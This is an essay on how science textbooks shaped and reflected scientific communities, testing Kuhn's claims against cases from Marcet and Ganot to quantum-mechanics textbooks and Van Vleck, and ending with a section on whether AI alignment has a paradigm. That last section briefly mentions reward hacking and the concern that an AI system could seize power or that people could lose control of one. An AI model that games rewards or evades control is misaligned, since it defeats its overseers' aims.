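Kaiser linked crowded classrooms to the teaching of quantum theory, which supports Bensaude-Vincent's objection that Kuhn, like Comte and Bachelard, overlooked how an audience might affect the contents of a science. Bensaude-Vincent also described textbooks as commercial products, subject to the technical, financial and political constraints of publishing.

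Kuhn left the audience out because he thought mature scientific communities were unusually isolated from laypeople, as he argued in the last chapter of *Structure*. Physicists write for other physicists, who share their standards, and can largely ignore what anyone else thinks of their work. Students then have to take the subject as physicists have made it. Kuhn also expected rival textbooks to differ in level and teaching details. Evidence that authors adapt their examples or the order of topics to their readers therefore does little to weaken his account, but evidence that readers, publishers or governments changed what authors claimed about nature would directly contradict it.

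### Chemistry for different readers

In *Communicating Chemistry* (2000), Lundgren and Bensaude-Vincent collected eighteen essays on textbooks and their readers between 1789 and 1939. They complained that historians used textbooks only as evidence of a period's normal science, and wanted to study the textbooks themselves as well.

Crosland (2001), reviewing the collection, describes how Jane Marcet came to write *Conversations on Chemistry* (1806). She thought the demonstrations at the Royal Institution in London went by too quickly, so she wrote a book of questions and answers in which a governess, Mrs. B., teaches two girls, Emily and Caroline. It reached its eleventh edition in 1828. Although Marcet wrote mainly for women, she kept the chemistry the same and changed the pace and form of the lessons.

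Other authors chose different material for women. *Lettre à ma nièce* (Letter to My Niece, 1855), by a French author named Guillaume, gave housewives practical information and introduced chlorine as a bleaching agent. Its readers would have learned how to use chlorine but not where it belonged among the elements, which does not conflict with what students learned from Thenard. Authors who considered chemistry part of a liberal education sometimes connected it with natural theology, which looks for evidence of God in nature.

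According to Crosland, many authors avoided theories as too contentious for readers who needed a solid foundation. This went beyond simplifying, since a student could finish such a book without learning that chemists disagreed about atoms. But the authors were also responding to the state of research. In one of the essays, Catherine Kounelis follows Thenard's treatise through successive editions and finds that he gave atomic theory more and more attention. His readers were still students, so changes in chemistry probably explain this better than changes in the audience.

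Crosland also points out that historians can easily study an author's strategy but find it very hard to study readers unless an institution prescribed a particular book. The essay on the École Polytechnique, a state engineering school in Paris, could compare the school's textbooks with lecture notes. In most other cases, the evidence concerns what authors thought their readers wanted.

### Crowded classes and quantum mechanics

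American physics after 1945 provides better evidence, because universities kept enrollment records. In the 1930s, J. Robert Oppenheimer taught quantum mechanics at Berkeley to about two dozen students at a time. He spent much of the course on what the theory means, such as how to understand a law that gives only probabilities. By the mid-1950s, a typical first-year graduate course had 40 to 60 students, and those at Berkeley and MIT had more than 100.

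Kaiser (2020), in *Quantum Legacies*, compared lecture notes from departments that grew at different times. Where enrollment was three times as high, teachers spent about a fifth as large a share of their time on the conceptual puzzles. At Duke University in 1950, Lothar Nordheim had a dozen students. He raised the puzzles in his first lecture and spent two more on the double-slit experiment, in which single particles build up a wave pattern. Nordheim had worked on the atomic bomb and later worked on the hydrogen bomb, so military research alone cannot explain why other physicists dropped these subjects. At Cornell, Dyson told a class almost three times as large that he would not follow the assigned textbook closely because it contained "too much philosophy".

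Two former members of Oppenheimer's group at Berkeley wrote textbooks that handled the puzzles very differently.

| | Leonard Schiff, *Quantum Mechanics* (1949) | David Bohm, *Quantum Theory* (1951) |
|---|---|---|
| The Schrödinger equation, the theory's basic law, first appears on | Page 21 | Page 191 |
| Space for conceptual questions | A few opening pages | Several opening chapters |
| What early reviewers praised | The homework problems | The clear explanations |
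| Later editions | 1955 and 1968 | None in his lifetime |

Schiff's book became the standard textbook. A Berkeley professor who assessed it for a possible third edition recalled that, when he was a student, it had kept him too busy for "pseudo-philosophical speculations". Kaiser thinks the problems in Schiff's book suited large classes, but Bohm's book had other disadvantages. Bohm refused to name names to the congressional committee investigating communists, and he lost his post at Princeton and left the country within months of the book's publication. Schiff became editor of the textbook series that included his book. The relative success of the two books is therefore weak evidence for the effect of class size.

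Kaiser's counts of textbook problems are evidence that readers influenced textbook content. Between 1949 and 1979, American physicists published 33 quantum mechanics textbooks for first-year graduate students, with 6,261 homework problems. Only about 10 percent of the problems asked students to discuss their calculations in words. By 1974, the number of first-year graduate students had fallen more than 60 percent from its 1960s peak. That year, Robert Eisberg and Robert Resnick published a textbook with long lists of discussion questions. In one, students had to find the fallacy in the claim that it is senseless to say a particle tunnels through a barrier, since nobody can detect it there. Three physicists at Rice University published a textbook in 1976 in which more than half of the problems called for discussion. At Stanford, short-answer and essay questions made up 40 percent of the comprehensive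 examination in 1972, nearly double their share in the previous decade.

The return of these questions counts against a simpler explanation, that physicists dropped the puzzles once they had got used to the theory. A change in students' interests around 1970 could also explain the return, and Stanford started an informal seminar on speculations in physics in the same year as the new examination. But small classes also kept the puzzles in the early 1950s, well before this change.

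### Publishers and the market for physics books

In the nineteenth century, a much larger group of new readers appeared in secondary schools. *Education and Textbooks* (Simon and García-Belmar, 2016) describes how governments brought science teaching to mass audiences for the first time while publishers were learning to print and distribute books on a large scale. Stereotyping let printers cast a page of type as a single metal plate and reuse it, and railways carried the books to distant customers. By mid-century, textbooks were a lucrative business in most countries. Some teachers still preferred to teach from their own notes, and authors and booksellers had to persuade them. Publishers regularly reissued successful books, often to fit new curricula as well as new science.

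The physics textbooks of Adolphe Ganot (1804–1887), a teacher in Paris, were among the most successful. They were translated into more than ten languages and became standard works in Britain. Josep Simon followed them through France and England in *Communicating Physics* (University of Pittsburgh Press). Ganot's 1851 treatise advertised a large collection of problems on its title page and contained hundreds of woodcuts, many of them showing demonstration instruments. These illustrations also showed teachers what apparatus they might need. Schools were buying such instruments for their physics cabinets, and this demand helped the French, German and British precision industries grow.

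Ganot's publishers and readers clearly influenced his choice of topics and illustrations. Simon went further in a 2016 article on Ganot's textbook science and the "invention" of physics. Crosland notes that in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries people regarded heat and much of electricity as parts of chemistry, and Lavoisier had opened his textbook with heat. Ganot's treatise covered heat and electricity in one course with mechanics, sound and light. Kuhn advised historians to identify a scientific community first and then ask what it shares, but a widely used textbook may help determine what kind of community a student thinks of joining. It is harder to show that textbooks did this for researchers, who also had academies and journals that divided up the sciences.

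By the 1960s, an author with a famous name could set terms for publishers. Feynman began teaching a new introductory course at Caltech in 1961, and he and his colleagues moved quantum theory into the first year. One of them sent interested publishers a form letter giving them three weeks to propose a price, a schedule and a share of royalties for Caltech. *The Feynman Lectures on Physics* sold more than 130,000 copies within six years. Feynman later conceded that the experiment had been too ambitious, and some of the material was too hard for first-year students. More advanced students and professors bought most of the copies.

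Kaiser (2012), in *A Tale of Two Textbooks*, used two physics books from the 1970s to show how production, marketing and adoption can blur the lines between textbook, scholarly monograph and popular best seller. One was *Gravitation* (1973), a textbook on general relativity by Charles Misner, Kip Thorne and John Wheeler. Dahn (2023) recounts in *Gravitation's attraction, 50 years later* that Misner, Thorne and Wheeler distributed a typewritten preliminary version to colleagues in 1970 for ten dollars, with a comment form at the end of each part. The preliminary version had 33 chapters, and the published book has 44 chapters and 1,279 pages. Dahn suspects that readers' comments account for some of the growth, though one surviving copy still has all its comment forms.

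*Gravitation* marks a core that a teacher could cover in one semester and leaves the remaining topics for longer courses. It also includes more history than most physics textbooks do, with boxes on figures such as the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös. Kuhn expected textbooks to contain scattered references to earlier scientists, so the book is not a counterexample to his view. The astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, reviewing it in 1974, complained that "rhetorical prose" took over whole sections. Readers and teachers had some influence on the book's length and plan, but there is no sign that they influenced its account of gravity.

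Kaiser's other example, *The Tao of Physics* (1975) by the physicist Fritjof Capra, compares modern physics with Hinduism, Buddhism and Taoism. According to the web page of its publisher, Shambhala, the book has appeared in more than 23 languages and sold strongly for thirty-five years. Capra relied on the "bootstrap" theory of Chew's group at Berkeley, in which no nuclear particle is more fundamental than the others. He finished the book in December 1974, a month after experimenters announced a new particle that helped convince physicists that nuclear particles are made of quarks. The entry *Fritjof Capra* on Kris Yotam's wiki reports that in 2006 the physicist Peter Woit criticized Capra for keeping to the bootstrap philosophy in later editions.

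In this case, a scientific claim stayed in print after most physicists had abandoned it, and general readers kept buying the book. A textbook for training particle physicists could hardly have kept the claim. The example shows that the market can affect the physics in a successful book, but the readers affected were outside the discipline.

### Russian textbooks in German and English

Before the 1860s, scientists in Russia worked mainly in Latin, French and German. Gordin's *Hydrogen Oxygenovich* describes the debates among Russian chemists about whether they could and should develop a system of names that would let Russian "hold" modern chemistry. Lavoisier had used French names to teach his side of a dispute, but the Russians were mostly trying to express a chemistry they already shared with colleagues abroad. A textbook in Russian could therefore use different vocabulary without making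 different claims.

Language had a greater effect on who received credit. Gordin's *Translating textbooks* (2012) compares the German translations of three Russian chemistry textbooks from the 1860s, by Friedrich Beilstein, Alexander Butlerov and Mendeleev. Butlerov's textbook on organic chemistry appeared in German in 1868, but Mendeleev's *Principles* did not until about 1891, long after chemists had confirmed his predictions. In an interview with the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2015), Gordin explained that Mendeleev's weak German and French also limited both his European reception and the foreign literature he could read. The mistranslation of "periodic" that misled Meyer was in a journal abstract, not a textbook.

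Soviet physicists later produced textbooks used around the world. Landau began the *Course of Theoretical Physics* in the late 1930s with his student Lifshitz, and it eventually reached ten volumes. According to EPFL, a Swiss university, Lifshitz did almost all the writing of the early volumes, and people joked that they contained "not a word of Landau and not a thought of Lifshitz". The *Course* has no general preface setting out its principles. It takes the shortest route to solving specific problems and spends little time on foundations. One of the English translators was John Bell, whose later theorem helped revive interest in the foundations of quantum theory.

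Landau tested would-be students with a series of examinations called the Theoretical Minimum. A candidate telephoned him, came to his apartment, left all books and notes outside a small room, and worked on a problem inside with only blank paper. Landau came back every 15 or 20 minutes to look over the candidate's shoulder, and if he said "hmm", something was wrong.

Hall argues in *The schooling of Lev Landau* that the values of Landau's school were already circulating in revolutionary Russia, and that Landau had trained at a time of unstable social relations. The style of the *Course* may therefore not come from his personality alone. Hall's account explains how such a school could form and last. It is also useful to compare with Kaiser's, because Landau's textbooks treat foundations as briefly as Schiff's, although he examined his students one at a time. Large classes may have pushed American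 teachers toward calculation, but they are not the only reason a physicist might write this kind of textbook.

The *Course* also supports Kuhn in one respect. Soviet and Western physicists accepted the same theories, so Western physicists could use an English translation of a Soviet textbook in the middle of the Cold War.

### Countries outside the main centers

Historians who study countries such as Spain, Portugal and Greece have organized a network called Science and Technology in the European Periphery (STEP). Teaching is a natural subject for them because these countries put much effort into scientific education that did not always lead to internationally important research. STEP's historians reject the idea that a few leading countries produced science and the others imported it. Their studies of authors and translators who adapted foreign science to local needs led Bensaude-Vincent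 to question whether "center" and "periphery" were useful terms.

Simon and García-Belmar describe how nineteenth-century students traveled to cities such as Paris, Giessen and Edinburgh, then returned home and worked with booksellers to translate and adapt the books they had used. The students also brought back an idea of what "French" or "German" science was like, which helped create the reputation of these centers. Some translations differed considerably from the originals. The French and German editions of Henri Regnault's popular chemistry textbook of 1850, for example, organized the subject in ways that reflected national, theoretical and personal interests.

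Simon and García-Belmar think that Kuhn's emphasis on indoctrination left little room for seeing textbooks as creative, and that adapting foreign knowledge is itself a way of producing knowledge. How far this contradicts Kuhn depends on what counts as knowledge. A Spanish translator who chose the parts of a French chemistry course that pharmacists needed had solved a real problem, but the result was a better course for them, which did not have to include any chemistry that was new to chemists in Paris. García-Belmar and his colleagues had used a similarly broad definition of creativity in their work on French textbooks.

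In a more recent chapter, from 2019, Simon studies the Physical Science Study Committee, an American group that wrote a new high school physics course in the 1950s. He treats the project as transnational, so the approach that STEP developed for smaller countries is now also used to study the most powerful one.

### When textbooks made different scientific claims

Textbooks in different countries sometimes gave students conflicting accounts of nature. Some American textbooks of the early nineteenth century presented Lavoisier's chemistry skeptically, beside the phlogiston theory, and left students to judge between them. The southern European textbooks that called his chemistry a partial change come close to this. Apart from Capra's bootstrap, these are the only cases considered here in which the scientific claims themselves clearly differed, and all of them date from a period when chemists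 were still coming to terms with Lavoisier. Kuhn expected textbooks to vary more in such unsettled times.

Readers also may not have caused the difference. An American author who explained phlogiston to students may have doubted Lavoisier. To separate the author's opinions from the audience's influence, a historian would need an author who taught different theories to different audiences, or letters in which a publisher asked for a change.

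The postwar quantum mechanics textbooks are a more serious difficulty for Kuhn, although they all taught the same equations. He held that a law has little content for students apart from the problems they solve with it, so he could not dismiss a change in thousands of problems as a teaching detail. If he was right about how students learn, class sizes in the 1950s affected what a generation of American physicists understood by quantum mechanics. Those class sizes depended on how many people wanted physics degrees and how many the universities admitted, so a community cut off from the rest of society could not have set them.

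## Quantum physics textbooks written during a revolution

Kuhn held that textbooks appear only after a revolution. Textbooks written during the quantum revolution are a good test of this claim, because that revolution lasted about 25 years and its main steps are easy to date. The graduate students who crowded into quantum mechanics courses in the 1950s learned equations that physicists had settled on by about 1930, whereas students a generation earlier learned quantum physics from authors who did not know how it would turn out.

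Planck introduced his energy elements in 1900. Einstein used them in 1907 to explain how solids absorb heat, and Niels Bohr used them in 1913 to explain the light that hydrogen emits. Physicists now call Bohr's model, together with the rules they added to it, the old quantum theory. Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger replaced it with quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926. Badino and Navarro chose quantum physics as the subject of their 2013 volume, *Research and Pedagogy*, partly because people in many fields helped develop it, whereas relativity was largely one man's work.

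### Sackur, Sommerfeld and Born

According to classical physics, equal numbers of atoms of any solid need the same amount of heat to become one degree warmer. Diamond at room temperature needs only about a quarter of that amount. Einstein explained this by supposing that a vibrating atom can gain energy only in steps of hν. Diamond's atoms vibrate so fast that one step is more than four times the typical thermal energy kT, so most of them gain no energy.

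Before Sackur, authors usually began with the heat capacities of gases and then turned to solids, where they described an unexplained anomaly. Badino and Navarro report that Sackur, in his 1913 book on thermodynamics and thermochemistry, was the first to begin with the solid, and that he hoped to interest students in his own line of research. His readers started with the old anomaly as the simplest case and went on to harder ones. Kuhn thought textbook writers received their problems from researchers, but Sackur chose which problems came first while physicists still disagreed about what quanta were. Einstein had explained the anomaly six years earlier, however, so the example is weaker evidence that writing a textbook leads to new results.

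Paul Drude's optics textbook, *Lehrbuch der Optik*, prepared students for quantum theory, although it did not cover the theory itself. Drude combined optics with electromagnetism and treated the unsolved problems on the border between the two as central topics for research. Students who learned optics this way already knew where the existing models of light and matter failed.

Sommerfeld had more influence than either. Midwinter and Janssen (2012), in *Kuhn Losses Regained*, call his *Atombau und Spektrallinien* (Atomic Structure and Spectral Lines, 1919) the "Bible" of the old quantum theory. He presented quantum theory mainly as a theory of atoms and their spectra, and calculated electron orbits with methods that astronomers had developed for planets, which made the subject accessible to astronomers too. He kept revising the book and toured American universities in 1922 and 1923. At Harvard,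 Edwin Kemble followed the book closely in what seems to have been the only course on quantum theory in the United States.

John Van Vleck, one of Kemble's students, complained about the result in 1928, writing that chemists tended to picture a physicist as someone "so entranced in spectral lines that he closes his eyes to other phenomena". The description had fitted Van Vleck himself a few years earlier, by his own later standards. This supports Fleck's claim that whoever selects and arranges the material for a synthesis also guides later research. It is better evidence than Fleck's own, because we know the course and at least one of its students.

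Other authors were more cautious. Fritz Reiche, who had earned his doctorate under Planck, wrote *The Quantum Theory* because scientists in other specialties wanted to understand the subject. George Birtwistle of Cambridge did no research on quanta but thought he understood them well enough to explain them. Both introduced the new physics within older frameworks and led their readers to questions that physicists already broadly agreed on. Birtwistle also kept to the Cambridge habit of solving problems with analytical mechanics, which Tripos candidates had practiced for decades. He and Reiche come closest to Kuhn's picture of the textbook author, although they too wrote in the 1920s about a theory that was still changing.

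In 1924 Max Born, a professor in Göttingen, turned his lectures on atomic mechanics into a book that he expected to become out of date. He called it "Vol. I" and wrote in the preface that he wanted to find out how far the existing principles were valid. A second volume would come closer to the final theory, he said, but might remain unwritten for many years. Heisenberg wrote the decisive paper on quantum mechanics the following summer. When the English translation of Volume I came out in 1927, Born said that he had always openly acknowledged the difficulties and had practically nothing to withdraw. He published the second volume with Pascual Jordan in 1930, and they promised another on wave methods. Wolfgang Pauli remarked in a review that the purpose of each volume in the series became clear from the virtual existence of the next.

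Born's first volume conflicts with Kuhn's account on two points. Born wrote it before the revolution, and he told his readers to expect one.

### Van Vleck's report on the old quantum theory

Van Vleck (1899–1980), who supervised Kuhn's doctorate in the 1940s, wrote one book just before quantum mechanics replaced the old quantum theory and another afterward. Historians can therefore compare what the same author did in both situations.

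The first began as an article on the theory of spectra. A committee of the US National Research Council invited Van Vleck to write it because some American physicists felt they had fallen behind Europe. Arthur Ruark read a draft and sent back 33 typed pages of criticism, much of it asking for more detail. The article grew into a book of about 300 pages, *Quantum Principles and Line Spectra*, and took up nearly all of Van Vleck's research time for two years. In February 1926 he added 13 manuscript pages to the proofs to cover the latest work, including Heisenberg's. He later joked that the book was "in a sense" obsolete by the time it left the press.

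Van Vleck built 11 of the 13 chapters around Bohr's correspondence principle. In Bohr's model, an atom absorbs or emits light at a different frequency from the one at which its electron orbits. An electron in hydrogen's lowest orbit circles about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ times a second, but the light that lifts it to the next orbit has a frequency of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵. The difference shrinks for larger orbits. For a jump from the hundredth orbit to the next, the two frequencies differ by only about 1.5 percent.

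Physicists used this agreement to guess new formulas. They worked out a result for a large orbit with classical mechanics, replaced the classical quantities with their quantum counterparts (the frequency of an orbit with the frequency of a jump, for example), and assumed that the new formula also held for small orbits. A reader could learn the procedure from Van Vleck's worked examples and apply it to other cases. Midwinter and Janssen consider this a good example of how textbooks pass on exemplars, and they note that Van Vleck took solutions from recent journals and explained them for people who wanted to do similar work.

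This supports Kuhn's transmission claim, but it also means that an author can teach exemplars before a field has a settled theory. Adolf Smekal disputed Van Vleck's choice in a review, writing that the selection of material was "heavily influenced by subjective viewpoints". Van Vleck had given only one paragraph to Smekal's own theory of how light and matter interact.

Van Vleck was candid about the failures of the old quantum theory and spent a chapter on atoms with more than one electron, which it could not handle. But he thought physicists could solve such problems within its basic framework. In 1963 Kuhn, his former student, interviewed him for an archive on the history of quantum physics. Van Vleck said that by 1924 or 1925 he had certainly realized there was "something rotten in the state of Denmark". Midwinter and Janssen find no sign of this in the book. A year after *Structure* appeared,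 Van Vleck had given Kuhn an example of a scientist making his past look more like the present.

### What counts as a Kuhn loss

In the ninth chapter of *Structure*, Kuhn discussed an older theory's successes that a new theory fails to match. He argued that scientists choosing between paradigms have to decide which problems are more important to have solved, because neither paradigm solves them all. He also thought that scientists sometimes return to something they had given up. Early in the seventeenth century, supporters of mechanical explanation tried to rid science of innate qualities. Newton's followers later accepted gravity as an innate attraction between particles. Kuhn called this a "reversion", which he distinguished from a step backward.

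The old quantum theory provides two different kinds of example. One is dispersion, the effect that makes a prism spread light into colors. Glass usually bends light more as the frequency rises, but near the frequencies that a material absorbs, the trend reverses. Nineteenth-century physicists had explained this by imagining charges on springs inside matter, each vibrating at one of the absorbed frequencies. Bohr's atom had orbits instead of springs. When Sommerfeld, Peter Debye and Clinton Davisson adapted the classical theory to it between 1915 and 1917, they wrongly predicted that the reversal would happen near the electron's orbital frequencies rather than the absorbed ones.

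Physicists could see the mistake because they already had the measurements. The theory's supporters tended to ignore it, as Kuhn would have expected. But Bohr raised the problem early, and Paul Epstein concluded in 1922 that the theory's foundations must be wrong. In 1924 Hendrik Kramers used the correspondence principle to find a formula that put the reversal back at the absorbed frequencies. Van Vleck gave the loss and its recovery a prominent place in his 1926 book, because the recovery was a striking success for the method he was teaching.

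The other loss was in the theory of how gases respond to an electric field, and Van Vleck did not mention it in 1926.

### The constant that changed and changed back

In a molecule of hydrogen chloride (HCl), one end is slightly positive and the other slightly negative. Physicists call such a molecule a dipole. Its dipole moment, μ, is the charge at each end multiplied by the distance between them. An electric field tends to line the molecules up, while their thermal motion keeps turning them out of line. The susceptibility of the gas, χ, measures how strongly it responds:

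χ = N(α + Cμ²/kT)

N is the number of molecules and T the temperature. The term α accounts for the field pulling the charges inside each molecule slightly apart. The other term describes how the molecules line up with the field, an effect that weakens as the gas gets hotter. Physicists call this the Langevin–Debye formula because Paul Langevin derived it for magnetism in 1905 and Debye adapted it to electricity in 1912.

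In classical physics C is 1/3, almost regardless of what the molecules are like, because space has three dimensions. If no direction is special, the square of the moment along any one axis averages one-third of the square of the whole moment.

In 1921 Pauli, who was finishing his doctorate under Sommerfeld, calculated C with the old quantum theory. He treated each molecule as a spinning dumbbell whose axis of rotation could make only certain angles with the field, a rule called spatial quantization, and got 1.54. The American chemist Linus Pauling repeated the calculation with half-integer quantum numbers, which usually agreed better with experiment, and got 4.57.

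These values follow from how a fast-spinning molecule behaves. If it spins about the field direction, the field pulls its positive end slightly toward that direction, which adds to the response. If it turns end over end, it moves more slowly while pointing against the field and so spends more time that way, which reduces the response. When the axes point in all directions equally, these effects cancel, and only molecules too slow to complete a turn contribute. The old quantum theory required every molecule to rotate, and the angles it permitted favored spinning about the field. The response therefore came entirely from molecules that should have contributed nothing. In Pauling's version, the slowest molecules could spin only about the field direction, and at high temperatures they alone account for 4 of his 4.57.

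The cancellation returns in quantum mechanics. A molecule with one unit of rotation can have −1, 0 or 1 unit along the field, and the squares of these numbers average 2/3. The square of its total rotation is 2, where the old theory had 1, so the share along the field is again one-third. Molecules without rotation are now allowed, and they supply the whole response, which makes C equal to 1/3 at ordinary temperatures.

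| Theory | Year in Van Vleck's table | C | Dipole moment of HCl (10⁻¹⁸ e.s.u.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1912 | 1/3 | 1.034 |
| Old quantum theory, whole numbers | 1921 | 1.54 | 0.481 |
| Old quantum theory, half-integers | 1925 | 4.57 | 0.332 |
| Quantum mechanics | 1926 | 1/3 | 1.034 |

The last column changes because measuring how the susceptibility varies with temperature gives only Cμ², so a larger C means a smaller μ. Pauli's C is 4.6 times the classical one, so his moment is smaller by a factor of √4.6, or about 2.15, which gives 0.481. The same calculation with C = 4.57 gives 0.279 instead of Pauling's 0.332, because 4.57 applies only in the limit of high temperature. Pauling (1926), in *The Quantum Theory of the Dielectric Constant of Hydrogen Chloride*, showed that C varied with temperature in the range that mattered in practice, so he calculated it for different temperatures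 and applied these values to existing measurements. His moment of 0.332 corresponds to a C of about 3.2.

Physicists could not tell from experiment that anything had gone wrong. Pauli proposed a test in 1921. The charges in a molecule can't be farther apart than its two nuclei, so if the classical formula implied a greater distance, it must be false. C. T. Zahn tried this in 1924 and found that the limit was 6 times the classical moment and 13 times Pauli's, so the test ruled out neither value. Reliable evidence for 1/3 came only after the old quantum theory had been abandoned. Before that, the best reason for doubt was theoretical. The correspondence principle led physicists to expect the quantum and classical results to agree at high temperatures, but they did not.

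This makes it a doubtful case of a Kuhn loss in 1926. Midwinter and Janssen treat Van Vleck's silence about it that year as consistent with Kuhn's account, and they show that he knew of Pauli's result in 1921, when he discussed the paper in a Harvard term paper. But Pauli had reported his new value without sign of concern, and Pauling submitted his paper six months after Van Vleck finished his manuscript. Van Vleck may have left the problem out because he had forgotten it, or because hardly anyone yet saw it as a problem.

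### Van Vleck tells the history

In the spring of 1926 Van Vleck realized that he could calculate C with the new mechanics. He sent a short note to *Nature*, but the editors asked him to shorten it, and Pauli and Lucy Mensing published the result first. Two others also published before him. Van Vleck then proved that C is 1/3 for a wide range of molecules, while the first papers had dealt only with the spinning dumbbell. This work became the basis of his second book, *The Theory of Electric and Magnetic Susceptibilities* (1932).

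Kuhn thought that textbooks written after a revolution "inevitably disguise" that it happened. Van Vleck used 121 of his book's 373 pages for the classical theory and the old quantum theory, including a chapter on how the latter had failed with susceptibilities. He apologized that this might seem like "unburying the dead". A student who read the book would have learned that physicists had held three theories in twenty years, and that the second was worse than the first on this subject. This is strong evidence that textbooks do not always disguise revolutions.

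The history was also useful to Van Vleck, because the old theory's failures made the new one look better, and he had done much of the new work himself. Midwinter and Janssen point out that he gave readers the impression that experiments had contradicted the old values all along. His own citations show that the reliable measurements came later.

Van Vleck did something similar with magnetic fields. Pauling's *The influence of a magnetic field on the dielectric constant* had shown that under the old theory a magnetic field should greatly change how HCl responds to an electric field. Experimenters found no such effect. Van Vleck made fun of the theory because "an innocent little magnetic field" could make part of the electric susceptibility negative. But Pauling had worked out this consequence only in 1926, after quantum mechanics had appeared, so the prediction had never embarrassed anyone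 who still believed the old theory. Kuhn would have recognized this as a winner's account, but it is much fuller than the scattered references to great scientists that Kuhn thought textbooks contained.

Kuhn's claim holds up better over a longer period. Late in life, Van Vleck began revising the book and cut its chapter on the old quantum theory to four typewritten pages, to make room for modern developments without adding a chapter. He never finished the new edition. Midwinter and Janssen suggest amending Kuhn's claim to say that authors eventually remove or tidy the history as textbooks go through new editions. One unpublished revision is weak evidence, and Mendeleev's later editions add only a little, since he rearranged his account of the periodic law but still credited some of his predecessors.

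Van Vleck told Kuhn about the constant in their 1963 interview. He said the old quantum theory had produced "wonderful nonsense" about susceptibilities, and he recalled Bohr calling the recovery of the constant one of the great arguments for quantum mechanics. As far as Midwinter and Janssen know, Kuhn never used the example.

### Methods that survived the revolution

Van Vleck kept the four chapters on classical physics in his planned revision because, unlike the history, they showed readers how to calculate a susceptibility. The student chooses a model of the molecule, calculates how a weak field changes its average moment, and averages over many molecules at a given temperature. The same three steps work in classical physics, the old quantum theory and quantum mechanics. The mathematics for the second step came from astronomers, who had used it to work out how planets disturb one another's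 orbits.

Midwinter and Janssen argue that this is an exemplar that lasted through two revolutions, whereas Kuhn expected a new paradigm to bring its own exemplars. They also use it to explain how Van Vleck could describe a fairly continuous development without badly distorting the past. Seth reached a similar view by studying Sommerfeld's school. He thinks revolutions change a science's principles more than its ways of solving problems, and he quotes Sommerfeld writing in 1929 that the new development was not a revolution but a "joyful advancement" of what already existed.

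Kuhn has a partial answer, since he allowed in *Structure* that a new paradigm usually takes over much of the old one's vocabulary and apparatus, though scientists use them differently. Van Vleck's second step fits this, because in quantum mechanics the quantity students calculate no longer describes a molecule turning through a definite path. But Kuhn thought students learn what a theory means by solving its problems. If they can follow nearly the same procedure in theories that disagree about whether electrons have orbits, the procedure alone can't teach them which theory is true.

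### Whether these books were textbooks

Kuhn's defenders could say that none of this matters because Van Vleck was writing for researchers. Midwinter and Janssen say that his books only "loosely qualify" as textbooks and that most of their readers were probably researchers. The first was a commissioned report, and the second appeared in a series of monographs. Van Vleck added more original research to the second after Pauli told him, "I don't republish my papers as a book."

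But Van Vleck wrote with students in mind, and teachers did use the books. Notes from his 1930–31 course at Wisconsin show that he relied on the supposedly obsolete 1926 book for almost two-thirds of the first semester. A colleague occasionally taught from the long chapter on quantum mechanics in the 1932 book. Pauli reviewed the 1932 book warmly, although Van Vleck had criticized Pauli's early work in it, and called it part handbook and part textbook.

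Whether Van Vleck's 1932 book was a textbook or a monograph makes little difference to the transmission claim, since readers could learn exemplars from it either way. It matters more for the invisibility claim. If the book was a monograph, Kuhn could still be right about the books most students use, despite its long historical chapter. The story of Planck and the ultraviolet catastrophe suggests that elementary textbooks do simplify the past much more than Van Vleck did.

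Whether these books count as textbooks matters most for Kuhn's statement about timing. A strict definition that excludes them protects that statement, but it also implies that textbooks are less important to scientific training than Kuhn thought. Sommerfeld's book was the basis of Kemble's course, and students of the old quantum theory had few alternatives to books of this kind, so under that definition a generation of physicists learned its paradigm without textbooks.

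Kuhn could instead count the old quantum theory as a paradigm, so that Sommerfeld was writing after Bohr's revolution of 1913. This works reasonably well for Sommerfeld and perhaps for Van Vleck in 1926, but not for Sackur, who published in the same year as Bohr, or for Born, who told his readers that the theory he was teaching them would not last.

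## Which account fits AI alignment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. It grew out of arguments by Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others that a very capable AI system could threaten humanity's survival. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning these worries into a technical agenda of five problems. These included reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and how to supervise systems whose work people can't fully check. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* describes research on AI's threat to human existence as maturing from "pure speculation" into a rigorous discipline. Nearly all of the field's textbooks date from 2024 or later. Like Born in 1924, their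 authors are teaching a subject without knowing what its settled form will be.

### Whether alignment has a paradigm

Alignment researchers often call their field "pre-paradigmatic", Kuhn's word for the stage before a first paradigm. *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, a draft chapter of the textbook *AI Safety Atlas*, says the field "is still pre-paradigmatic" because researchers disagree about the core problems, how hard they are and what a catastrophe would look like. Some expect an AI system to seize power, while others worry more about people losing control gradually. The chapter adds that some researchers' agendas seem hopeless to others.

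Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* applies the term to alignment in general and to agent foundations, the theoretical specialty the group works in. According to Dovetail, researchers agree on a cluster of problems but not on concepts, theories or methods. This is compatible with Kuhn's view that a paradigm wins followers by solving problems they already consider acute.

The most detailed dispute is about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports that people often call this specialty pre-paradigmatic and that several of its foundational problems remain unsolved. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that it never was. He thinks it inherited nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and from connectionism,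 the study of networks of simple units as models of the mind. For example, in 1959 the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied individual neurons in the brain by finding what made them respond, and interpretability researchers do much the same with artificial neurons.

Sharkey also finds smaller paradigms within the specialty, which he calls waves. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that neural networks contain parts that people can interpret. But many neurons responded to several unrelated things, an anomaly that nobody could explain at first. In the second wave, researchers supposed that a network represents more features than it has neurons, and they used a method called sparse dictionary learning to separate the features. By 2025 this approach also had anomalies. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature, and features found with a small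 dictionary split into finer ones with a larger dictionary. Sharkey thought that a crisis had begun.

*Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* takes the opposite view. It gives the hypothetical example of someone who measures a quantity that rises both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, and concludes that it represents two unrelated things. A physicist would recognize the quantity as entropy. Researchers without the right concept can therefore collect accurate observations and still misunderstand them, which is close to Kuhn's description of fact-gathering before a paradigm.

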